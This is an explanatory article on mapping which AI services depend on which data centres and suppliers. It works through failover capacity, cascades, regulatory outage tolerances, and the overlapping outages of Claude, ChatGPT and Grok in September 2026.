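# Mapping which AI services depend on which data centres, and how far an outage would spread

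## AI services, data centres and how outages spread

An AI service is software that passes its users' requests to a trained AI model and returns the model's answers. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, a building that supplies large numbers of computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Most organisations that use AI subscribe to a tool from another company rather than owning a data centre. That company pays a second company for access to a model, and the second company may rent its computers from a third. When a data centre fails, many of the people who lose a service therefore have no contract with the data centre's operator and do not know who it is.

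A service has a dependency on another service or facility if it stops or degrades when the other fails. A dependency map records which institutions, applications, suppliers and facilities rely on which others, so that people can work out before a failure who would lose what. Several kinds of organisation make such maps, each from a different starting point. Cloud operators know their buildings well but know little about what their customers' customers do with the computing. A hospital or bank can find out which of its own functions use an AI tool, but often knows nothing about what the tool's maker relies on. Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee banks, hospitals and other essential services, look for suppliers on which many institutions rely at once. Insurers do the same, because one event could bring claims from many policyholders together. The task is not new for customers, since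 NFPA 1600, a continuity-planning standard that Idaho National Laboratory quotes, already requires an organisation to identify dependencies "across functions, processes, and applications".

The question became pressing in 2026, when military strikes put data centres in the Gulf and in Russia out of action. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin describes Russians struggling afterwards to send email, make payments and navigate the streets. Martin also notes that data centres in the Middle East are becoming more expensive to insure.

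### From the consulting room to the building

Some hospital doctors use an ambient scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. These tools have spread quickly. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports 48% adoption at Stanford Health Care in California, where executives had expected 30% by that stage. *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (American Hospital Association, 2026) describes a 27% cut in time spent on notes per appointment at Intermountain Health, among clinicians who had used the tool at least ten times, and a nurse at another health system who saved about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift. The association was advertising a webinar with Microsoft, which makes the tool in both cases, so these are probably favourable examples. Still, when the tool stops working, staff who have planned a shift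 around it must find time to write the notes themselves.

When the doctor ends the recording, the audio travels over the hospital's network and the internet to servers that the tool's maker runs or rents. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, its own scribing service, HealthScribe, then transcribes the speech, works out who was speaking, divides the conversation into parts such as small talk and treatment plan, picks out medical terms, writes summaries, and links every sentence of the draft note to the dialogue it is based on.

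The summaries need a large language model, but the tool's maker does not have to own one. Its software can send the transcript through a model API, an interface that lets other software send requests to an AI model, and receive a draft. Microsoft's scribes, DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot, rely on Azure OpenAI, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026 a change to Azure OpenAI went wrong and the scribes stopped processing notes. Microsoft's notices, reproduced in Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026), show that new notes were processing normally within nine hours of the first notice. Engineers then had to reprocess consultations from the period of the fault, and Microsoft closed the incident almost five days after it opened.

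The company behind the model may not own the computers either. It may run its models in another company's data centre under a contract called a compute lease. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names the outside firms that handle its business customers' data. In July 2026, Cloudflare delivered content from a site near the user, Okta handled sign-in, and six companies supplied cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras. The list gives countries, including 23 for Microsoft, but no buildings, and it doesn't show which supplier handles a particular request.

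Each request goes to a region, a cloud provider's named group of data centres in one area. A region contains availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres that the provider builds to fail separately from the region's other zones. AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions, according to TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones*. The white paper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) describes how AWS separates its zones. Zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one flood or fire should not reach two of them, but close enough to copy data between them in a few milliseconds. They share no generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them to draw power from independent substations. It also staggers software updates so that a bad one does not reach every zone at once. Fred Lherault of the technology company Everpure, quoted by TechChannel, describes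 a zone more loosely, likening it to a computer room inside a city's data centre. The effect of a fire that destroys a building depends on which description fits.

The bottom layer is the data centre building. Power comes in from the grid, batteries and generators cover interruptions, a cooling plant removes heat, and fibre cables link the computers to other sites and to the internet. The chips there produce the draft, which travels back up through the same layers to the doctor. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires the person using the scribe to check the draft before adding it to the patient's record.

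The doctor sees almost none of this, and the contract may not help. Under PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026), which sets the terms for its scribe, the tool relies on hardware, network connectivity and other services that are "not under the control of PointClickCare". The clause doesn't name the suppliers or their locations.

### Training and inference

Data centres do two jobs for AI, training and inference. In training, large numbers of chips work together, often for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The trained model is a set of files. Inference means running that model to answer requests, such as the doctor's. The developer copies the files to every site that does inference, and those sites can then work without the one that did the training.

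If an inference site fails, the requests it was handling fail too, and the doctor notices almost at once. How long the outage lasts depends on whether other sites hold the same model and have spare chips. If a training site fails, the scribe keeps working that day and probably for months. The developer is affected first, because its training run is interrupted. It can resume the run elsewhere only if it kept copies of the work at another site and can find enough chips. Customers are affected later, when a better model arrives late, and some never notice.

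Some facilities do both training and inference, including two of the Russian sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. An outage at such a facility can cut users off immediately and set development back for much longer. A developer may also be able to switch training chips to inference when capacity runs short, which makes a training site a potential reserve. Anyone who leaves buildings labelled "training" off the map will miss both possibilities.

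### Control plane and failover

The control plane is the set of systems that manage the machines that do customers' work, by handling sign-in, configuration and routing. It starts new virtual servers, which become part of the data plane once they are running. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail than data planes because they are more complicated, and designs its data planes to keep working without them. A control-plane fault can therefore leave existing work running while nobody can start, change or move anything.

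This matters most for failover, which means moving work from a failed facility or supplier to one that still runs. A recovery plan that starts new servers after a failure depends on the control plane during the outage. AWS advises customers to have the extra capacity in place beforehand. Suppose a scribe company spreads 300 requests a second evenly over three zones, each able to handle exactly 100. If one zone fails, the other two can serve 200, and a third of the requests fail or wait. To serve all 300 after losing a zone, the company needs capacity for 150 in each zone, or 450 in total, which is 50% more than normal demand. With *n* zones sharing the load equally, the spare capacity needed is 1/(*n* − 1) of normal demand, or about 33% for four zones and 100% for two. AI chips are expensive to leave idle, so it is worth asking a supplier how much spare capacity it actually holds.

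Even ample spare capacity in other zones does not protect against every fault. The analyst firm theCUBE Research, writing about an outage that began in a cloud's control plane, notes that zones share regional control systems, identity services and DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. A failure in any of these can affect every zone at once. Regions are more separate, though AWS lists a few exceptions among its own regions. In the February incident, Microsoft had to repair the Azure OpenAI fault in all the model regions that its scribes used.

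After a failover, moving work back to the original data centre is a further step. In August 2026 a fault in a supporting service at a US data centre disrupted Dragon Copilot. According to IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot impact* (2026), the incident ended only after Microsoft had repaired the infrastructure and then reversed the failover.

### Dependency, cascade and common-cause failure

Accounts of large outages often run together three things that a map has to keep apart:

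- Direct dependency: a scribe stops because the model API it calls has stopped.
- Cascade, a failure that spreads because other services relied on, or took over load from, what failed first: one region fails, its traffic moves to a second region, and the second overloads and fails as well.
- Common-cause failure, in which several services fail together because each relied on the same thing: two rival scribes stop in the same minute because both makers rent space in one data centre.

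Accurx (2026) describes a small cascade that kept British clinicians from starting its scribe for 95 minutes on 27 April 2026. The scribe is powered by another company, Tandem Health, which had made a change that caused its database to use more memory for each request. As use rose that Monday morning, the database ran out of memory, and the sign-in service that relied on it began issuing invalid tokens, the digital passes that let users in. Clinicians went back to taking notes by hand, though Accurx's other products kept working. In the terms of Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, the scribe's reliance on Tandem's sign-in service would be a first-order dependency, and its reliance on the database behind that service a second-order one. A clinic that had listed only Accurx when mapping its dependencies would have missed both.

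Cascades seem to spread wide more often than deep. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) cites statistics in which failures rarely affected infrastructures four or five steps from the start. It also describes a 2004 case in Rome in which a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications site. In a single step, the flood closed check-in at Fiumicino airport, caused delays at banks and post offices, and left the local power distributor without remote monitoring and control. The statistics come from media reports, which probably miss small and distant effects. They also count a whole infrastructure asset as one step. The doctor's request passed through several companies' software before it reached a building, and a fault five layers down can still stop the note.

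Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, observe that a common-cause failure can set off a cascade. For example, a flood could disable two sites, and their displaced traffic could overwhelm a third. They also describe escalating failures, in which one failure worsens another that began independently. In the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, broken monitoring software kept operators from containing a fault on the power lines.

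The labels matter because the remedies differ. Spare capacity can stop an overload from spreading, but it doesn't help a customer whose main and backup suppliers are both in the building that failed. Observers outside the companies may struggle to tell which pattern caused an outage. When several chatbots have overlapping outages, as on 3 September 2026, they may share a failed supplier, users leaving the first may have overloaded the next, or the timing may be a coincidence.

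### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical links

Engineers studied these problems in power, water and telephone networks long before AI services existed. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four kinds, drawing on events such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's power crisis. An interdependency runs both ways. For example, a data centre needs the electricity grid, and the grid's operator may use software that runs in the data centre. Each direction is a dependency, and the four kinds apply to either. Lewis and Petit, who work at Argonne National Laboratory, where the scheme originated, call it the most widely used in homeland security. Researchers elsewhere have also adopted it, including Laprie and colleagues in Toulouse.

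A physical link carries goods or resources. An inference site needs cooling, a constant supply of electricity, and replacement parts when equipment wears out. Fuel deliveries for its generators hardly matter in an ordinary week but become very important during a long power cut.

Cyber links carry information. The scribe needs the model's reply, a valid sign-in token, and a directory entry with the address for its request. Most links between the doctor and the region are cyber links, which is how Accurx's scribe could fail without any loss of power or damage to a building.

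Geographic dependency arises from physical closeness alone. For example, two AI companies might compete, buy from different suppliers and exchange no data, yet lease data halls on the same flood plain. Their contracts and network traffic would not reveal this connection, so finding it requires comparing their locations.

A logical dependency works through human decisions, including contracts, prices and rules. If a cloud provider loses one site and reserves its remaining chips for customers with priority contracts, a hospital's AI scribe can slow down even though its own region is undamaged. Similarly, an attack on one operator can raise insurance premiums for every operator in the area. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that logical dependencies have become a catch-all for "human factors" and that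 assessments rarely include them. That is a serious gap for AI services, because a priority clause in a compute lease may determine which customers keep their service when chips are short.

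## Choosing the failure, the users and the measure of harm

Whoever makes a dependency map has to decide what fails, whose work counts, how heavily that work relies on the failed service, and what to count as harm before collecting any records, because these choices determine which records are needed. A hospital checking whether its AI scribe would keep working if one data centre failed needs different records from a central bank checking whether payments would continue if a whole region failed.

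### What fails, and for how long

If a single building fails, the rest of its availability zone may keep working. If a whole zone fails, its work has to move to the region's other zones. If a whole region fails, customers also lose the control systems that its zones share and any backups they kept there.

Failures can also be partial. In October 2025 a fault in the directory entry for a database service disrupted an AWS region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that servers already running stayed healthy while new ones failed to start. A scenario in which the whole region goes down would miss this difference.

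If a service returns within minutes, software can often retry its requests, and users see only a pause. If the outage lasts several days, staff doing the work by hand fall behind, and displaced customers compete for the same spare chips. If the data centre never reopens, the map also has to cover how long new chips take to arrive and who could rent out capacity until then.

The scenario should also state what happens to the data. A power cut usually blocks access to files without destroying them. A fire may destroy them, so recovery depends on where the operator kept copies and how recent they are. Data may also survive but be unreliable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), which sets out what the UK's supervisor of banks and insurers expects of them, warns that keeping a service running on unreliable data can do more harm than suspending it. For example,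 a scribe that files notes under the wrong patient is worse than one that is switched off. Incorrect responses can also stop a failover from working. In the October outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account details then sent it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system only if its responses failed, not if they were invalid.

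UK financial firms have to plan for disruptions that are "severe but plausible". The scenarios in the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, include corrupted data, the loss of facilities or key people, and the loss of a critical outside supplier. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests making a test harder by removing more resources or removing one for longer. It accepts that some firms could not cope with the loss of power or telecommunications, but still wants them to test scenarios in which they expect to fail, because managers learn the firm's limits from such tests. After the 2026 strikes, a bank would struggle to argue that the sudden loss of a whole data centre is implausible.

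### Whose functions count

Starting with a list of important buildings could easily make a map of AI data centres unreliable. For example, the list might count a campus with six halls as one site in one state and as six in another. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes similar problems with a US database created after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate assets, and the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. It included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations separately. An inspector general found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets.

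The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018, started with functions instead of assets. It published a list of 55 functions, such as distributing electricity and providing internet routing, whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the country. CISA's *National Critical Functions* describes working from each function to the organisations that produce it together, and then to the assets, systems and networks that support it. Under this approach, an AI data centre belongs on the map if a function depends on it, whatever its size. The Congressional Research Service describes current federal policy as a mixture of this approach and the older one, and a 2024 presidential memorandum gave lists of important assets and organisations more weight again.

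A single firm can work in the same order. UK banks and insurers must identify their "important business services", which each deliver a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. An internal service such as payroll does not qualify on its own. But if a trade cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it, the Prudential Regulation Authority treats the clearance step as part of the trading service. An AI tool would usually enter a bank's map in the same way, as one step in a service for customers.

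The FCA lists considerations for choosing these services, including how many clients use each one, how vulnerable those clients are, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere. It is easy to misjudge whether clients could get an AI service elsewhere, because rival tools may run in the same data centre.

### Grades of reliance

Once a function is on the map, each of its dependencies needs a grade. Four grades cover most cases:

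| Grade | What happens when the AI service fails | Invented example | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | The function ends with the service | A telephone line answered only by an AI agent | How long callers can go without it |
| Degrades | The function continues, but more slowly or less well | Fraud checks that fall back on simple rules | How much quality or capacity remains |
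| Can wait | Work queues until the service returns | Overnight summaries of insurance claims | The deadline, and how fast the queue clears |
| Has a manual substitute | People take over | Clinical notes that doctors write themselves | How many staff it takes, and for how long they can keep it up |

Each grade applies to a particular function's use of a service, because the same model may be indispensable to a bank's telephone line and only a convenience to its marketing department. Grades also change as an outage goes on. Overnight summaries can wait until morning, when the staff who need them arrive, and doctors can write their own notes more easily for a day than for a month.

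Financial firms in the European Union already record something similar. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The official instructions on EUR-Lex set out four levels of reliance for services that support critical or important functions: not significant, low, material and full. With material reliance, a disruption of more than "a few minutes/few hours" has a significant but manageable effect. With full reliance, a disruption immediately and severely damages the function for a long period. These levels combine how soon harm begins, how bad it is and how long it lasts. A function that stops at once but could safely stay off for a day fits none of them well, so a mapmaker who starts from the register should record the timing separately.

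The supplier can't grade how much a customer relies on its service. Google Cloud's *DORA*, a guide to the register for its customers, provides some of the entries but leaves the level of reliance for the customer to fill in. Google can see how much computing a bank buys, but not whether the bank's staff could do the same work in a spreadsheet.

### Tolerable outage

A function's tolerable outage is the longest it can be interrupted before serious harm follows. UK financial rules use a slightly broader term, impact tolerance, which the Prudential Regulation Authority defines as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service. An impact tolerance must include a length of time and may add another measure. For example, a firm might set a maximum number of hours for which a service can run below a certain percentage of its normal capacity.

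A firm can find the limit by supposing that the service is unavailable for some period and asking whether serious harm would follow. If not, it lengthens the period and asks again. It must ignore the cause and probability of the disruption, because a customer is equally unable to make a payment whether the cause is a flood or a faulty update. The limit also has to hold at peak times. A six-hour outage of a payment service could leave people unable to pay rent if it happens on payday, but may do little damage on a quiet Sunday.

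"Serious harm" needs a definition too. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) sets the limit at the first point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or a risk to market integrity. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), the FCA uses "intolerable" for harm that consumers cannot easily recover from, such as a loss that the regulated firm cannot put right. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2021), written for the London insurance market, places milder effects on a scale. It classes short-lived trouble with no financial damage as an inconvenience, even if customers remain unhappy after compensation. The association suggests combining the scale with the percentage of customers or transactions affected.

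How long an outage can be tolerated depends on whose harm is being measured. In an example from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a firm looks after securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers may be unable to settle trades, and after eight, the damage to its reputation threatens the firm itself. The firm can focus on the six-hour limit, since meeting it also meets the eight-hour one. A map that recorded only the eight-hour limit would miss the earlier harm to customers.

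Firms set these limits themselves, with their boards' approval, so two banks may give different figures for much the same service. A supervisor who combines their maps should record the reasons for each figure. The limit still applies when a bank hands the work to a supplier, and the bank remains responsible if an AI company's outage causes it to exceed the limit.

### When the supplier recovers first

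Comparing the tolerable outage with the time a supplier needs to restore its own service can be too generous. HubSpot's *Incident report for October 20, 2025* (2025) describes an example from the day of the AWS disruption. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, normally puts background jobs, such as scheduled emails and data imports, into an AWS queue. When the queue failed at about 3 a.m. Eastern time, HubSpot's software automatically sent new jobs to a backup queue, where they were safe.

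HubSpot then had difficulty moving the jobs back. A bug in the way its software checked message sizes stopped some jobs from being reprocessed, and the program that replayed the rest was slow. HubSpot cleared the backlog at 9:11 p.m., about 18 hours after the trouble began. By its own timeline, AWS had announced restoration at 3:50 p.m., more than five hours earlier. Amazon's *AWS service disruptions outage update* (2025) says all AWS services returned to normal at 6:01 p.m. Eastern time, which makes the gap about three hours. AWS was still repairing some customers' data warehouses the next morning.

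*Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (Bayyavarapu, 2026) uses the HubSpot case to argue for measuring a supplier's recovery separately from the recovery of the work. A dashboard may show every component running while documents sit unapproved in a queue. HubSpot's functions also differed in how much delay they could tolerate. Scheduled emails could wait and eventually went out, but sales calls had to work at the time they were made.

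Simple arithmetic shows how a backlog stretches an outage, even without a bug. Suppose jobs arrive at a steady rate *a*, the service can process them at a higher rate *c*, and it stops for a time *t*. When it returns, *at* jobs are waiting. It also has to keep up with new arrivals, so it clears the backlog at a rate of only *c* − *a*. The whole disruption, from the first delayed job to an empty queue, lasts

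*t* + *at*/(*c* − *a*) = *tc*/(*c* − *a*).

If 100 jobs arrive an hour and the service can process 125, a three-hour outage leaves 300 jobs waiting. Once the service is back, the backlog shrinks by 25 jobs an hour and takes another 12 hours to clear, so the disruption lasts 15 hours, five times as long as the outage. A customer that can tolerate ten hours of late work would need this supplier back within two hours. The formula holds only if every job waits. If users give up or do the work by hand, the queue is shorter, though some of the work may never get done.

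### What to count

People often describe an outage by a single number, and the choice of number can decide which outage looks worst. Suppose that three separate AI services each fail for eight hours, and that the payments in the last row can tolerate six:

| Invented outage | Companies affected | People who use the tool | Transactions delayed or lost | Essential functions past their tolerable outage |
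|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeeping assistant | 6,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Consumer chatbot | 1 | 900,000 | 1,500,000 | 0 |
| Payment screening | 4 | 300 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The bookkeeping outage affects the most companies but the fewest transactions. The chatbot outage affects the most users. The payment screening outage affects the fewest users, because only 300 bank employees operate the tool, but millions of people could be waiting for their money. Anyone making a map should therefore state whether "users" means the people who operate a service or the people who need its results.

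Counting essential functions comes closest to measuring serious harm, but if the same outages lasted two hours, the final column would contain only zeros. A count of one could also represent either four small banks or most of a country's payments. Keeping the measures in separate columns is safer than combining them into a score, because any combined score hides a judgement about how many delayed invoices equal one missed wage payment.

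Suppliers measure outages by what they can see in their own systems. AWS publishes a summary after an outage if, among other triggers, a significant percentage of control-plane requests failed or the fault affected a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. An outage too small to trigger a summary could still stop the only AI scribe a hospital has. Better figures would have to come from the organisations that lost the service, and BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, says many are reluctant to share them for fear of damage to their reputation.

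### An example with two providers

The later calculations use two invented AI providers, North and South. North runs its model only in data centre A, and its demand peaks at 600 requests a second. South runs its model in data centre B, where it has capacity for 500 requests a second and demand of 400. Half of North's demand comes from customers who can switch to South, including a hospital that uses North for its note tool. The other half comes from customers who have no alternative.

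South's sign-in system runs only in A, and the customers don't know this.

The scenario is the complete loss of A at North's peak. Requests per second conveniently measure how much service disappears, but they give the hospital's notes the same weight as anyone else's, so the hospital needs a separate line. Its doctors can write notes by hand, so the tool falls in the last of the four grades.

Something like South's arrangement caused failures in the October 2025 outage. For about an hour and a half, customers of AWS's data-warehouse service in every region could not run queries with one common type of login. AWS traced this to a defect that made the service look up users' groups in the region that had failed, so customers who had chosen other regions still depended on that one. The hospital is in the same position, and its map shows North in A and South in B with no connection between them.

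## Why it is hard to tell which data centre an AI service uses

Customers of real AI services often know no more than the hospital in the example, even after an outage. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, failed within the same few hours. Only SpaceXAI, the SpaceX AI business that many reports still call xAI, gave a location, and it named a city rather than a building.

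### The outages of 3 September 2026

The times that the companies gave, in UTC, overlap as follows:

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 to 17:07 | An outage at its "Memphis compute center" |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | Fix in place at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A "routing error" |

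The ranges reflect small differences between reports. WIRED puts Anthropic's first alert at 13:23, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status record, puts it at 13:26. Both are announcement times, and the fault may have begun some minutes earlier. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although the times it gives put Claude seven minutes earlier. These gaps are too small to tell from the announcements which service failed first.

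Claude's outage was partial. Anthropic identified the cause within 15 minutes of opening the incident, and by 15:25 only two of the affected models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had raised error rates. A spokesperson told Gizmodo the "infrastructure issue" had affected the Claude website, two work tools and the API, but did not say whose infrastructure it was.

OpenAI's outage is harder to measure. The company told WIRED that its routing error lasted 34 minutes, from 14:43 to about 15:17. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, lists an incident that opened at 14:58 and closed almost two hours later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) calls this a second period of errors, while other reports describe a single incident. The difference matters to anyone who had planned to switch between the three services.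 In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three had problems for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's error to the end of Claude's. If OpenAI's fix worked fully at 15:17, the three outages overlapped for only 34 minutes.

### Azure, Cloudflare and displaced users

When several services fail together, people suspect a shared supplier, and sometimes they are right. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a case from June 2025, when Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds and many of its APIs returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, then lost several services because they relied on outside storage that had failed with Google Cloud. A customer who had bought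 from both companies for safety could have lost both at once.

In September 2026, people initially suspected Microsoft's Azure cloud and Cloudflare of causing the outages. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, still lists Azure as a possible but unconfirmed cause. It also dates the outages to 3 June 2024, more than two years too early. People who build dependency maps look up past failures in such databases, so a guess from the first hours could lead them to link Azure to every service in the entry.

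According to WIRED, Azure, Cloudflare and AWS reported no outages that day. That is weaker evidence than a denial, because a company's status page can miss a fault. Tauschek notes that during an AWS outage in February 2017, the console AWS used to run its status dashboard relied on the storage service that had failed. Still, a cloud failure large enough to stop three AI companies would normally disrupt thousands of other customers too, and reporters who looked found no sign of that. Little evidence supports the Azure and Cloudflare theories.

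Tauschek offers another explanation, that users and automatic retries moved from the failed services to the others and added to their load, which would make this a cascade rather than a common-cause failure. ChatGPT's trouble began about 80 minutes after Claude's, which is consistent with a cascade. But a routing error can disrupt a service without a surge of users. OpenAI traced about 40 minutes of disruption in an earlier outage to a configuration change that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Extra users might have made a similar fault worse on 3 September, but only OpenAI has the traffic figures that would show whether they did.

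Third-party monitoring found a rise in failed requests to Google's Gemini between about 14:45 and 15:15, almost exactly the 34 minutes of OpenAI's routing error. Perhaps ChatGPT's users were trying Gemini instead. Google listed no incident that day, so it is uncertain how large Gemini's problem was, or whether it had one.

### The Memphis lease

Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceXAI did not name the partners, but Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it rents computing from SpaceX in Memphis.

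Anthropic's lease with SpaceX grew quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts of it. In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of one data centre, Colossus 1. By June, SpaceX was describing the lease as covering capacity across Colossus and a second facility, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. In an earlier filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX said it was training its next Grok model at Colossus II.

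If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else, and a fault confined to Colossus 1 would have affected Claude but not Grok. A fault at Colossus II, or in a network or control system that the sites share, could have affected both. SpaceXAI's phrase "Memphis compute center" doesn't show which of these happened. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it couldn't make the data*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away.

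Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved its work to other suppliers, Memphis came back in stages, or the two faults were unrelated. The faults seem more likely than not to be connected, since the landlord and its tenant had outages within minutes of each other and the landlord then apologised to its tenants. This is still an inference, because Anthropic has not said publicly, as far as is known, that its infrastructure issue began in Memphis.

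The case for including OpenAI is much weaker. Its outage began more than an hour later, the company gave a different cause, and SpaceX was not among the six cloud suppliers on OpenAI's July list of outside firms. The established facts are that three companies had overlapping outages, that a failure in Memphis stopped Grok and affected other tenants, and that Anthropic rented capacity there.

Some information came out later. OpenAI's incident page now carries the heading "Write-up published". In October Anthropic disclosed new lease terms of up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in the registration statement for its planned share sale. SpaceX's filings since June have not named Anthropic, but they refer to a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Bloomberg identified this customer as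 Anthropic on 29 October. The filings show that Anthropic relies heavily on SpaceX, but not where Claude's requests were running on the morning of 3 September.

### How much timing can prove

In the first hours of the outage, Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. A rough calculation shows how unusual this is and how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

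Suppose each of three services has λ outages a year, each lasting *d* hours, at random moments within the *T* hours of the year when outages can occur. Each service is then down for a fraction λ*d*/*T* of that time. A three-way overlap begins when one service fails while the other two are already down, and any of the three can be the last to fail. If the services are independent, the expected number of three-way overlaps a year is about

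3λ(λ*d*/*T*)².

If each service has 50 three-hour outages a year, spread over all 8,760 hours, the formula gives 0.044 three-way overlaps a year, or one every 23 years. Independent services can overlap much more often than this, because outages cluster at times when demand is high and engineers are making changes. If all the outages fall within the same 2,000 working hours, the formula gives 0.84 overlaps a year, or one about every 14 months. A three-way overlap therefore does not need a common cause. All three of the September outages began during working hours, on a Thursday morning in California.

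Timing is even weaker evidence when one of the two events is not an outage. Claude also had an outage in early March 2026, within days of the military strikes on data centres in the Gulf, and a claim spread that the strikes had caused it. A service with 50 outages a year has about a one-in-three chance of starting a new one in any given three days, so the timing does little to support the claim. The claim sounds reasonable because Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, has data centres in the region.

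The claim is true only if Anthropic was running something Claude needed in the damaged buildings, or if work displaced from them overloaded the sites where Claude did run. In the first case, errors should have begun when the buildings lost power, and users whose requests went to the Gulf should have been affected most. In the second, other customers of the overloaded sites should also have had trouble. A fault confined to Claude's sign-in pages, with the model API still working, would count against both explanations. Without evidence of this kind, the dates are not a good reason to map a link between the Gulf data centres and Claude.

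### Endpoints that choose a region for each request

Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI know where their own software runs, but their customers often can't find out, partly because the location changes from one request to the next. A customer's software sends requests to an endpoint, a network address that the provider supplies. With a global endpoint, the provider picks a region for each request, usually one with spare chips. This makes the service more reliable, since requests can avoid a region that is having problems, but the customer's requests no longer go to a single location.

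The main cloud platforms let customers limit, to different degrees, where their requests are processed. According to their 2025 documentation, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI all offered worldwide routing and, for some models, processing in a single region. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep requests within a larger area, such as the United States or the European Union.

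The platforms differed more in what they told customers afterwards. Amazon published the regions that each routing option could use, and recorded in the customer's activity log which one had handled a request. Google warned that customers of its global endpoint could neither control nor know which region processed their requests. Microsoft kept stored data in the geography the customer had chosen, even when it processed a request elsewhere. A hospital that asks Microsoft only where its data is stored could therefore get a correct answer but still misidentify the region that processes its requests.

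Where a log exists, the customer needs to check many entries to find the regions that are rarely used. If a region handles 2% of requests, a random sample of 100 log entries has a 13% chance of missing it (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A region that the provider uses only for failover will not appear in the log until a failover happens. To identify such regions beforehand, the customer needs the list of permitted regions, and ideally the order in which the provider would use them.

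Choosing a single region removes most of the uncertainty, but the customer loses the protection of global routing, which could be the wrong choice for a function that can tolerate only a short outage. A log that records the region gives the customer much of the same information without restricting routing, though neither method identifies the building.

### Leases between competitors

Rival AI companies can depend on each other for computing, though people tend to assume they are independent. The companies behind Claude and Grok compete for the same customers, but one was paying the other more than a billion dollars a month for computing, and both services failed on the same morning. A business that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup might have thought it was protected from such an outage.

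Customers would not normally see such a lease. Tauschek advises businesses to record the model supplier, cloud, region, identity provider and network path behind each important use of AI. A business could record all of these without discovering that two of its suppliers rent from the same landlord. To find this out, it has to ask each supplier which companies own the data centres that supplier uses, and compare the answers.

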